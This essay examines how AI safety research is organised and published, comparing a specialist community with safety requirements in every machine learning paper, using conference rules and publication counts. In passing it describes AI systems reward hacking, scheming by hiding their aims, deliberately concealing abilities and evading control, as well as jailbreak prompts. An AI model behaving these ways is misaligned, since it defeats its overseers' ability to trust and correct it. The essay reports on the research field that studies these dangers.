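# AI Safety as a Separate Research Field or a Standard in Every Machine Learning Paper

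## The two options and how machine learning research is published

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from highly capable artificial intelligence. The harm might come from misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend; misuse, where people turn a system to destructive ends; or loss of control, where people can no longer correct a system or switch it off. Most of these systems come from machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at a few large annual conferences, so a dispute about how to organise safety research is largely about what those conferences should require.

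One option is to make safety the job of a specialist community, whose researchers share a topic and have their own venues, reviewers, funders and training. The other is to make it part of every machine learning paper, much as every experimental paper has to report its methods. A safety requirement that applies to every paper, whatever its topic, is an in-paper standard. A conditional standard falls between the two options and applies only to papers that make a certain claim or release a certain thing. These approaches can be combined, for example when specialists devise a test that a general conference then requires of every paper. Research on security, privacy and fairness has in each case ended up with some mixture.

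### How a paper reaches a main conference

The main conferences are the large general venues for machine learning and language processing. The best known are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and ACL (the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics). They fill the role that journals have in most sciences. Authors take the conferences' rules seriously because acceptance counts heavily in hiring and promotion.

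NeurIPS describes its 2026 process in a handbook, and the other conferences work in much the same way. The organisers issue a call for papers with a list of subject areas and a deadline. Authors write up to nine pages in the conference's template, leave out their names, and upload the file to OpenReview, a website for managing peer review. The program chairs, the few researchers who run the process that year, can desk-reject a paper, meaning they turn it away before review, if it breaks the rules on length, format or anonymity.

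The remaining papers go to reviewers, volunteers who are mostly authors themselves. ICML aims for three reviewers per paper. The reviewers score each paper and comment on it, the authors reply, and a discussion follows. An area chair, a more experienced researcher in charge of a batch of papers, then weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs, who each oversee about ten area chairs, try to keep the standard consistent across batches, and the program chairs make the final decisions with them. For NeurIPS 2026, authors submitted their papers in early May, and the conference set 24 September as the decision date.

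NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions to the main track, up from 9,467 in 2020. The conference accepted 5,290 of the 2025 submissions, about a quarter, with the help of 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs. The program chairs acknowledge that growth has made reviewing noisier. Many area chairs were new to the job, and even experienced reviewers may struggle with young topics, which still have few experts. These reviewers and area chairs would also have to handle any requirement added to every paper. ICLR (2026) collected 76,139 reviews for its conference that year. Spending ten more minutes on each to read and judge a safety section would have taken volunteers about 12,700 hours.

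Conferences give specialists some room outside the main program through tracks and workshops. A track is a separate stream of papers with its own chairs and criteria. NeurIPS has one for position papers, which argue for what the field should do, and judges their significance differently from that of ordinary results. A workshop is a small meeting on one topic, attached to the conference. Its organisers choose their own reviewers, so a new specialism can have specialist reviewers well before it has its own conference. NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for 2026. Many workshops publish no formal proceedings, so authors can show early work there and still submit it to the main track later.

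Authors may post a preprint, a public version that no reviewer has approved, before they submit a paper or while it is under review. NeurIPS and ICML both allow this, though ICML forbids authors to advertise the work as an ICML submission during the review. By the time a conference rejects a paper, its method may have been in use for months.

### Where a safety requirement could act

The publication process starts with the call for papers. In 2026, ICML listed safety as one topic within "trustworthy machine learning", next to fairness, privacy and robustness. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* lists 21 subject areas, none with safety in its name; the nearest is probably "Socio-technical aspects of AI". This matters because NeurIPS tries to give each area chair papers from a single subject area. Without a safety area, a safety paper is more likely to go to someone whose main interest is another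 subject.

The NeurIPS 2026 paper template ends with a checklist of sixteen questions on rigour, ethics and impact. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable and justify each answer in a sentence or two. NeurIPS desk-rejects papers that omit the checklist, but answering "no" is generally not a ground for rejection. A conference could add a safety question to the checklist with almost no effort and automatically check that it was included, but enforcing a good answer would be harder.

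That falls to the reviewers, and the review form partly determines what they look at. On the form that NeurIPS used in 2026, they mark quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and the whole paper from 1 to 6. There is no separate mark for safety, but reviewers can raise it under limitations, where they judge whether the authors have dealt adequately with the implications of the work, or by ticking a box for major ethical concerns, one of which is "Safety and security". The guidance also tells them to reward authors who are frank about possible harm. This is sensible because authors would otherwise have a reason not to mention it.

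If a reviewer or area chair flags a paper, it can go to ethics review, a second review by other people. In its call for volunteer ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each to take up to five papers. Ethics reviewers advise on risks and suggest changes, but only the main program committee can reject a paper, which it does on ethical grounds in rare cases of gross violation. Ethics reviewers judge papers against the conference's Code of Ethics. The code's safety clause covers foreseeable ways a technology could injure or kill people through direct use, side effects or misuse, but it does not name loss of control.

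Under the same NeurIPS guidance, reviewers who find that a paper ignores the harmful uses of its method may ask for a revision in the final version or recommend rejection, as they would with any other fixable fault. Conferences can therefore already make safety a condition of publication, but they have not agreed on when to do so.

### One paper under three arrangements

Suppose two doctoral students invent a training method that brings a language model to the same accuracy with 30% less computation. Their paper has a proof, some experiments and a comparison with older methods. It is an awkward case for safety because the method harms nobody, yet it makes every model cheaper to train, including the models of people who take no precautions. The method might also change how well a model keeps to its safety training, which the students have not checked.

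If only a specialist community handles safety, researchers who propose a new optimisation method do not have to test how it affects safety. Experts in optimisation review the paper as optimisation research. Perhaps a year later, a safety researcher trains one model with the method and one without it, then compares how easily users can get each to give dangerous instructions. The safety researcher and those who review the results know how to do this work. But no one is required to run the test, and by the time someone does, the method may already be widely used.

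Under an in-paper standard, the students must address safety before they publish. They know the method better than anyone, and they are the only people certain to be involved before publication. But they do not know safety, and their reviewers may not either. Unless the standard names something specific to measure, they will probably write boilerplate that could go into almost any paper. NeurIPS tried a similar requirement in 2020, when it asked for a broader-impact statement in every paper, describing the possible social consequences of the work.

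Current rules would require this paper to say almost nothing about potential harms. The NeurIPS checklist guidance asks authors to mention a direct path to harm, but a paper on a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks need not discuss how someone might use it to make deepfakes faster. ICML's *Research Ethics* likewise excuses authors from a full treatment of speculative risks from general-purpose methods. There is a good reason for both exemptions, since without them many papers would include guesswork. Still, requiring a safety analysis in *every* paper would mean reversing them, because general-purpose methods are the ones that make AI systems more capable across many tasks.

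A conditional standard would apply to the students only if they did something that triggered it. If they also released a large language model trained with their method, they would have to describe safeguards against misuse. The NeurIPS checklist already has a question about this for high-risk models and datasets. Or a conference might require anyone who claims that a training method leaves safety behaviour intact to report results on a named test. Such rules are narrow enough for a reviewer to apply. But the students could avoid them by not releasing a model or making a safety claim, and the method's effect on other people's models would still go unexamined.

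### What counts as AI safety

AI ethics is research on harms that AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. It overlaps with AI safety, and some researchers do both, but Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety to philosophical arguments about existential risk and ethics to critical theory and the social study of technology. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, using lists of keywords and a language model as a filter. They found 2,874 papers on safety alone, 2,959 on ethics alone and 609 that mixed the two. More than 80% of collaborations were within one field. The exact figure depends on their keywords, since a single term from the other list was enough to make a paper "mixed", but the choice of keywords is unlikely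 to explain such a wide gap.

By this count, safety alone makes up 2.8% of the papers, and the share rises to 6.3% when ethics and mixed papers are included. Calling all of these papers "safety" therefore more than doubles the reported amount of safety research.

ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, uses a different definition. It counts research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with minimal adverse side effects. This includes work on bias and on robustness, the ability of a system to cope with unusual or hostile inputs. It excludes most work on privacy as well as research agendas, so it would ordinarily leave out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that gave the field much of its technical program. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 articles met the definition between 2018 and 2023,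 some 2% of all AI research. This figure and the 2.8% measure different things in different bodies of literature, even though they are close in size.

ETO would not count the students' paper as a safety paper, because it excludes new variants of gradient descent (the standard procedure for training neural networks) and papers whose only link to safety is a short impact assessment. A conference could therefore put a safety section into every paper it accepts without increasing ETO's total. This makes a count of safety papers nearly useless for judging a safety standard that applies to every paper, though it can track the growth of a specialist community.

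Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, so work on bias and misinformation belongs as much as work on catastrophe. They point out that where the field's boundary is drawn influences who reads and works with whom, and whom governments treat as an expert. A narrow boundary may leave useful work on present harms without funding or attention. This argument has some force as advice on setting priorities, but the wide definition makes it harder to compare ways of organising research. It makes fairness research part of AI safety, so the history of fairness research can no longer serve as an independent example of what happens when a concern enters the main conferences. The narrower definition, which covers only serious harm from highly capable AI, allows that history to be used for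 comparison.

### Five questions for each case

Rules that look alike on a conference website can work very differently in practice. Five questions bring the differences out:

1. Who must comply: every author, or only those who make a certain claim or release a certain thing?
2. What is there to check: that a passage exists, that it is true, or that a test gave a certain result?
3. Who checks it, and do they know the subject?
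4. What happens to a paper that fails?
5. What measurably changed afterwards?

A recent rule unrelated to safety shows how the answers fit together. Language models sometimes invent references, and authors who use them to write sometimes fail to notice. In 2026, ICLR checked all 19,525 submissions for whether the works in the reference list exist and whether their details are roughly right. A program looked up every reference in bibliographic databases and on the web. Because it raised many false alarms, area chairs and then program chairs went through the flagged papers, so at least three people saw each one. Where they confirmed an invented reference, they rejected the paper without further review, subject to appeal. ICLR made 779 desk rejections that year for all causes, and it gives this check as one reason for the high number.

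Four of the five questions have clear answers for this rule. It could be enforced because a database can show whether a reference exists, but not whether a paragraph on the dangers of cheaper training is correct. The fifth question is hard to answer even for this rule, because ICLR gives no separate figure for papers with invented references, and one year's rejections don't show whether authors became more careful.

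## How AI safety grew outside the main conferences and then entered them

AI safety began among people who rarely submitted to the main machine learning conferences, and most academics ignored it for roughly its first fifteen years. By 2025 those conferences were publishing more than a thousand safety papers a year, though none had ever required authors to work on safety. The field's history is therefore good evidence of what a specialist community can do by itself and what it misses while working separately.

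### Institutes, forums and a bridge to machine learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. He wrote about existential risk, the danger that a machine able to improve itself might escape control and end human life. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an essay on how the field organised itself, credits these writings and his very long Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing in many of today's prominent researchers. Much of the discussion moved to LessWrong, an online forum, and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems act according to human values.

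Only a few academics took up the subject. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described the paperclip maximiser, a machine that pursues the harmless goal of making paperclips so competently that it uses up everything else, including people. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote the AI safety community off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their wariness to how people react to someone recruiting for a religion.

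*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and five co-authors posted as a preprint in 2016, gave machine learning researchers something they could work on. It divided the worry into five problems:

- **Negative side effects:** a system does its task but damages things that its instructions never mentioned.
- **Reward hacking:** a system finds a way to collect its reward without doing what the designers wanted.
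- **Scalable oversight:** people have to supervise a system although they can check only a little of its work.
- **Safe exploration:** a system that learns by trial and error has to avoid the errors nobody can undo.
- **Distributional shift:** the world differs from the training data, and the system's behaviour gets worse, perhaps without warning.

Most of these problems had a counterpart in the older literature. Roytburg and Miller connect side effects with Bostrom's paperclips, reward hacking with Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines, and scalable oversight with the problem of supervising a superintelligence. But a doctoral student could now study reward hacking in a simple video game and report a number, without holding any opinion on superintelligence. Work on other questions, such as how an ideal agent should reason about itself or why it would let people correct it, stayed largely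 with MIRI and the forums because nobody knew what to measure to answer them.

### Nonprofits, training programmes and funders

In the early 2010s, people who wanted substantial resources for AI safety research tended to join companies such as DeepMind, which offered more computing power and research time than a university could. OpenAI later gave its researchers similar freedom. From about 2022, as these companies began to sell products, they tightened control over what their staff could publish.

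Researchers who didn't want to work at a company or university could join nonprofits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which evaluates the most advanced AI models. Training programmes supplied these nonprofits with recruits. The largest programme, MATS, pairs people early in their careers with mentors, and its applications grew about twentyfold in three years.

Most of the money came from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The best-known of these funders, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the publication is part of the closed circle that its essay complains about.

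The community now had its own venues, funders and training, but it had nothing quite like a conference's reviewers. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must win the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong. The moderators say that a job in alignment is not enough. This process screens people more than results, because no one has to check a member's later posts.

### The case for working apart

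Machine learning papers usually show that a method improves on earlier ones on a benchmark, a shared test with a score. This works well for most of the field, but not for questions about systems that do not exist yet. Someone who asked in 2010 whether a capable machine would resist being switched off had no machine to test and no earlier method to beat. A NeurIPS reviewer would have asked for experiments and would have been right by the conference's standards. The specialist community could work on the question anyway, and it already had hypotheses about what to look for when language models became capable enough to test.

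Safety researchers most often cite speed as their reason for publishing outside the main conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, described people who expect human-level AI within two years and feel they cannot spend time writing. Preprints greatly weaken this argument, because researchers can share their work before a conference officially accepts it. But writing the paper properly and answering reviewers can still take weeks.

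A specialist venue also has reviewers who share the authors' premises. For example, the value of a method for catching models that deliberately hide their abilities depends on whether models will ever do that. Sceptical reviewers at a general conference may spend their reviews on that question and never get to the method, which specialists would assess straight away. Similarly, authors at cybersecurity's own conferences rarely have to prove that attackers exist. However, reviewers who all accept a premise have little reason to question it, even if it is wrong.

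### The case against

Transformer quotes a team of researchers who compare work on scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims while appearing to cooperate, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers badly wanted a positive result, which affected how they interpreted ambiguous behaviour. The team points out that most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed dangerous AI was near. The team wants stricter evidence because it takes the risk seriously. It identifies conditions in which groupthink is likely but does not establish how many of the findings are wrong.

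The charge of rediscovery is easier to check. Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network computes its answers by examining its internal parts. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to this work ignore the main conferences and so reinvent existing methods. Many academics joined in anyway. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained in 2024 that students need advisors and funders need people to fund. A reviewer who knew the older literature would often have spotted a reinvented method in an afternoon. Ordinary conference reviewing does this job tolerably well, even when it does others badly.

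Dependence on a few funders makes a mistaken research direction harder to notice. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Whether or not he is right about the research, it is a weakness that a young researcher who agreed with him would have few other places to apply for money.

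Research done inside companies receives the least outside scrutiny. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers in a large review process, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances. The former employee added that researchers avoid projects they do not expect to get cleared. This complaint is about companies, but it is relevant to specialist communities because many of the specialists work there.

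Several of Transformer's readers thought the criticism unfair. One called it a few years out of date. Another wrote that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference. The same reader said that the UK's AI Security Institute had offered £15 million in grants to draw in academics and found twice as many projects worth funding as it could afford. Neither reader cited sources, but the claim about MATS at least fits the growth in conference papers since 2023.

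### Why safety researchers skipped the main venues

In 2023 Krueger published a short post on LessWrong about conversations with safety researchers outside academia, whom he had urged to submit to machine learning conferences. Transformer lists the three answers he got: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were all too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

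Krueger responded to all three answers. To the first two, he said that people the researchers had never met might have useful expertise, and that anyone can learn to write a paper or hire someone who knows how. He thought the third answer was the real one and a sign of bad incentives, so he proposed that funders pay only for work that outsiders can read and judge. He also suspected, in what he called a cynical view, that staying out of the conferences protects researchers' territory, because newcomers have to ask the people already working in the area, and no one better qualified turns up to make their work obsolete.

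The replies on the forum were divided. One researcher estimated that aiming at conferences would halve the amount of research and internal discussion for some people, and would do more harm if it changed what they chose to study. He thought that a blog post without jargon could reach machine learning researchers just as well, and that a preprint would serve anyone who needed something to cite. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that most of the benefit of a publication goes to people other than its author, so authors who consider only what they themselves gain and lose will publish too little.

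Few readers accepted the suspicion about territory. Forum posts are open to everyone, and authors who write informally are more likely to lose credit for their ideas. But two commenters who worked in machine learning, or knew people who did, said that outsiders find the forum harder to read than papers, and that some conclude the author has nothing precise to say.

The disagreement is about what writing for outsiders achieves. If it only translates finished work, someone else can do it later, and a busy researcher is right to put it off. But one participant who had published both reviewed papers and forum posts said that reviewed papers forced him to think more clearly, and that forum authors can easily mistake duplicated work for progress. If he is right, the writing is part of the research. Krueger's proposal also shows that donors can set a standard, as conferences do. University researchers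 submit to conferences because their careers depend on it. Donors had freed safety researchers from that pressure and could have restored it.

### Specialist venues

The community has since gained more formal venues, although they are small. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, with attendance by invitation, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. Its second was at UNESCO's Paris headquarters on 24–26 February 2026, the dates Werner (2026) gives in *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI'26*. The proceedings followed in July, nearly five months later, so a specialist venue does not automatically publish quickly.

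IASEAI's proceedings site lists 58 items. One proposes an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and another predicts foot complications in diabetic patients in Ontario. The association set out to bring safety and ethics together, and much of what it publishes would not count as AI safety in the narrow sense. Roytburg and Miller, whose own study is in these proceedings, observe that even IASEAI's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in different tracks.

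AAAI, a large general AI conference, opened a special track for alignment papers at its 2025 meeting. The track lets specialists present their work at a venue that other researchers already respect, as workshops do on a smaller scale. One such workshop series, SC4AI, applies the theory of voting and collective choice to AI ethics and safety. It has run since 2023 and will meet at AAAI in Montréal in February 2027.

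### How much safety research the main conferences publish

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) provides the fullest count so far, based on 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences are general machine learning or AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three concern language processing, and three concern ethics and society. The paper defines AI safety narrowly, as concerning only serious dangers from highly capable systems.

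A language model sorted the papers in two stages. It first used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. It kept doubtful cases because the second stage could remove papers but not recover them. This left 3,172 candidates for safety. In the second stage, a later version of the model with a much longer prompt assessed how central safety was to each paper and removed those where it was a minor topic. It also recorded each paper's topic, methods and the harms it mentioned. After this stage, 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers remained.

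| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The share of papers on ethics stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. Safety overtook ethics in 2025, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. Safety grew fastest after 2023, once chatbots were in wide use and governments had started to talk about catastrophic risk.

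Part of the rise in safety papers comes from how Silva and Oduro define them. Under their rules, a paper on fooling a narrow image classifier counts as reliability, while a paper on fooling a large language model counts as safety. Many researchers who study attacks switched from images to chatbots, which raised the count of safety papers although their interests had hardly changed. Interpretability papers also count as safety if they give general insight into how models work, even if they study toy models, but this rule does not explain the growth. Without interpretability and closely related work, the number of safety papers still rose from about 15 in 2020 to 865 in 2025, or from 0.2% to 4.3% of all papers.

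Silva and Oduro also report that 97.1% of safety papers appeared at the seven machine learning and language conferences, and only 63 at the three ethics conferences. Those seven conferences published 97.5% of all the papers in the collection, so the 97.1% is almost exactly what chance would produce and does not show a preference for the mainstream. The collection also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and IASEAI, so we can conclude that plenty of the field's work now goes through the main conferences, but not what share.

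It is also unclear whether these papers come from specialists who have started to submit or from general researchers who have taken up safety. A detail in Roytburg and Miller's data supports the second explanation. Under a wider definition of safety, they found 9,634 authors whose papers were all on safety, but only 1,233 of them had more than one paper in the set. Some of the rest are students starting their careers, but many probably work mainly on other topics. If so, ordinary machine learning researchers now work on safety occasionally without being required to.

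The main conferences take up some parts of AI safety far more than others. Interpretability accounts for 34.9% of the safety papers, red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) for 19.3%, and alignment training for 18.2%, or 72% altogether. Almost 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements. The theory of ideal agents, MIRI's original subject, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 (about six papers) to 0.6% in 2025 (about eight). Its share fell because other safety research at the main conferences grew much faster, and most of that research studies things that can be scored.

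### Why only 28 papers on control, scheming and dangerous capabilities

Silva and Oduro found 14 papers on scheming and deception, 11 on evaluating dangerous capabilities, 2 on control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to) and 1 on biological risk. That makes 28 papers in six years, or 1.3% of safety research, on the dangers that safety researchers most often cite as the reason for their field.

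One possible explanation is that the main conferences filter such work out. Reviewers who want a benchmark may reject a study of a hypothetical danger, and authors who expect this may not submit. One of Transformer's readers wrote that some safety groups do not publish at conferences because academics are not interested in what they study. But Silva and Oduro collected only accepted papers, so we cannot tell from their data whether reviewers rejected such work or nobody submitted it. ICLR leaves its rejected submissions online, so someone could test the filtering explanation directly by comparing acceptance rates by topic.

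There is better evidence that such work appears elsewhere. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether advanced models can act stealthily and recognise their own situation, abilities a scheming model would need. Their paper is in the proceedings of IASEAI, which is not one of the ten conferences. Dangerous-capability evaluations are often new datasets or benchmarks, and Silva and Oduro excluded the conference tracks for those. They also excluded workshops and company reports, where fast-moving work usually comes out first.

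The count probably also misses some papers because it gives each one a single main topic. A method for detecting lies from a model's internal activity might go under interpretability, and a test of whether a model helps with weapons might go under red-teaming. Silva and Oduro had a second model repeat part of the sorting, and the two models agreed on the broad group of topics 85% of the time. But control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk are all in one group with safeguards and general evaluations of harm. The 85% figure doesn't measure whether the models sorted papers correctly within that group, and a few mistakes would change a count of 2 or 11 considerably.

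Even adding every paper on monitoring, third-party auditing and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave) brings the total to only 62, under 3% of safety papers. These topics are scarce in the main tracks under any reasonable classification. The most likely reason is that researchers who work on them publish elsewhere, but it is unknown whether they prefer other venues or expect rejection.

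A conference that wanted every paper to report on dangerous capabilities would need reviewers who know the subject. Its main track may have published only a few papers on it in six years, so most of the experts would have to come from outside.

### Whose harms the narrow definition leaves out

Silva and Oduro made their count as part of a study of anti-Blackness, not to measure the growth of safety. They start from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white and prosperous man, as if he were humanity in general. They suspect that AI safety does the same when it defines whose suffering counts as catastrophe and whose counts merely as bias. They note that the leading AI companies' risk frameworks call for precautions when a model could help build weapons or escape control. Most have no such trigger for racial discrimination, though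 Cohere's and NVIDIA's do.

They stated in advance what results would count against their claim, and the results supported it. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race, 6 of those only as a property of a dataset, and none names a Black community. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, only 3 describe the harm in the vocabulary of safety. More than half of the 254 appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of the collection.

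Silva and Oduro acknowledge that some of this follows from their definitions. They told the model to file social bias under ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem for advanced models, so papers on racial bias could hardly end up under safety. For this reason they also recorded each abstract's vocabulary separately from its class. That helps, but "bias" is the ordinary technical word for unequal treatment by a model, and using it does not mean the author considers the harm minor. Silva and Oduro report that only 11.3% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, against 77.8% in ethics. The coding rules matter a great deal here. A mention of catastrophic risk alone did not count, so a paper about preventing human extinction could be recorded as mentioning no harm to people.

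Their claim that severity has nothing to do with where the field draws the line between catastrophe and bias is harder to support, because the study does not measure severity. The claim rests on Wynter's theory and on documented damage in health care, hiring and policing. A defender of the narrow definition could answer that dividing the work between safety and ethics does not rank one above the other, and that ethics research has kept its share of the conferences while safety grew.

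That answer works less well for harms that safety methods cause. Silva and Oduro found papers showing that toxic-language filters and alignment training treat speakers of African American English worse. These papers were presented and published as ethics. So a safety researcher can build a filter, show that it blocks more dangerous text on average, and never learn from colleagues in the same specialism that it also blocks harmless text from one group. An in-paper standard based on the narrow definition would have the same gap, because the researcher could meet it without testing the filter on more than one dialect.

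Both the counts and the argument depend on a language model's reading of abstracts, so a paper that discusses race only in its main text is not counted. The two models agreed on 98% of the first-stage decisions to keep or drop a paper. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.89. Kappa was only 0.46 for whether safety or ethics was central enough to a paper, so the total of 2,182 is less certain than it looks. One of the two authors reviewed 131 disagreements between the models and sided with the original labels in 73% of them. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, and both models may have made the same mistakes there. Such errors could shift the totals, but they are unlikely to have produced a rise from 34 papers to 1,282.

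The choice of definition makes a far bigger difference. Silva and Oduro matched their papers with those of Roytburg and Miller, whose wider definition follows the research programme of Hendrycks and colleagues and includes robustness and explanation in general. Of the matched papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva and Oduro's first stage put only 27.3% under safety, with 31.0% under reliability and 32.1% under general machine learning. The two studies agreed on ethics for 81.1% of papers. Researchers seem to have a fairly settled idea of what AI ethics is but not of what AI safety is, which would be a problem for any conference that wanted to require AI safety.

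### Who writes papers with whom

If safety and ethics divide the harms between them, it matters whether their researchers work together. Roytburg and Miller built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers among the 6,442 they collected, and linked any two who had written one together. They found that 83.1% of links join two people in the same camp, a proportion known as homophily. The figure is 73.5% for links that involve a safety researcher and 68.2% for links that involve an ethics researcher.

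The overall figure is higher than both of its parts because a link between the camps is counted in each camp's figure but only once in the total. If safety has 1,000 internal links and these are 73.5% of its links, it has about 361 links to ethics. Those 361 are 31.8% of ethics' links, which leaves about 773 within ethics. The overall figure is then (1,000 + 773) / (1,000 + 773 + 361), or 83.1%. The numbers fit exactly if every author belongs to one of two camps, but 51% of the authors in the network had published on both subjects or written mixed papers. Roytburg and Miller seem to have sorted these people by the way they lean, so a link "within one camp" may join authors who have also worked on the other camp's subject.

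Two camps of about this size would show homophily of roughly 50% if people chose co-authors without regard to subject. To test whether chance could explain the higher observed figure, Roytburg and Miller used two null models, which are artificial networks that keep some features of the real one and randomise the rest. The first keeps every link and shuffles the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors. The second keeps each author's number of co-authors but picks those co-authors at random. They ran each model 1,000 times, and the real network was more divided than chance would explain in both comparisons.

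This test is easier to pass than it sounds. Authors get their labels from their papers, and co-authors share a paper, so their labels tend to match whatever their preferences. Shuffling the labels removes this built-in match. Two unrelated specialisms within machine learning would probably also show a strong division. Without such a pair for comparison, it is hard to tell whether safety and ethics are unusually far apart or just two different subjects.

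Roytburg and Miller's other main result concerns the people who connect the camps. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, then counted how many of these chains pass through the best-connected people. They found that 88.1% pass through the top 5% of authors. (The abstract says 5% of papers, but the results table ranks authors.) The share is 86.4% in the networks with shuffled labels and 77.0% in the redrawn networks. Almost all of the concentration therefore arises because a few people write papers with many others, as is true in science generally. Contact between safety and ethics depends on a small number of people, as do most contacts in the network.

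The distances between authors are even less discouraging. A chain of at most five links connects 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% if the labels were shuffled, so there is some separation. But the figure for pairs of ethics authors is only 15.0%. By this measure, an ethics researcher is slightly closer to a random safety researcher than to another random ethics researcher.

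Roytburg and Miller want conferences to use mixed review panels. They also propose shared benchmarks that would test both whether a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its safety training, and whether it treats different groups of people fairly. Such a benchmark would catch a toxicity filter that works well on average but fails speakers of African American English.

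## NeurIPS 2020: a broader-impact statement in every paper

Safety research spread through the main conferences without any rule that required it. Of these conferences, NeurIPS has come closest to an in-paper standard, by requiring a broader-impact statement in every 2020 submission. The rule covered all the effects a paper might have on society, of which AI safety is only a part, and it lasted one year. But it applied to more than 9,000 submissions, and several teams have since studied the statements.

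### How rarely authors discussed harm before 2020

Influential machine learning papers almost never discussed potential harm before NeurIPS asked for broader-impact statements. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Bao and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, recording how each one justified its project, which qualities of the project it praised and whether it considered negative consequences. Fifteen papers connected the project to a societal need, and one discussed its potential for harm.

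According to Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), the papers came from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and the team coded over 3,500 sentences from their abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions. The coders reached substantial agreement on which values a paper expressed (a kappa of 0.61), and it is easier to judge whether a paper discusses harm at all. The team chose famous papers because other researchers imitate them, so the result may not hold for ordinary ones. Researchers in 2008 also had less reason to discuss harm, since machine learning affected far fewer people then.

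*It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht et al., 2018) proposed changing this habit through peer review. Hecht and eleven colleagues published it on the blog of the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the ACM, the main professional society for computing. They wanted reviewers to examine the negative effects of research as well as the positive ones, and expected this to encourage research and policy that would reduce the harm. Peer review is an attractive place to intervene because almost every researcher has to go through it, whatever their topic or employer. NeurIPS adopted the idea two years later, but gave authors much more control over the content of the statements than it gave reviewers.

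### What authors and reviewers had to do

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required a statement of each work's "potential broader impact", including "its ethical aspects and future societal consequences". Authors had to discuss "both positive and negative outcomes". The statement went after the main text and did not count towards the eight-page limit.

In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) said that work that was very theoretical or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen" still needed the section, but the section could say that the discussion did not apply. The two students with a cheaper way to train language models would have qualified for this exception. Before anyone submitted a paper, NeurIPS also supplied boilerplate. Authors whose work was theoretical could state that they foresaw no consequences for society, and everyone else could follow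 a pattern that named a positive impact, a negative one and the result of a system failure.

NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) explain two questions on the review form about broader impact and ethics. One was whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work, which reviewers could answer with yes, no or partially. The guidelines repeated the call for papers but did not otherwise describe an adequate statement. The other was whether the submission raised ethical concerns, for example because it would reinforce unfair bias or had injury as its main purpose. Reviewers had to keep that answer separate from the paper's score.

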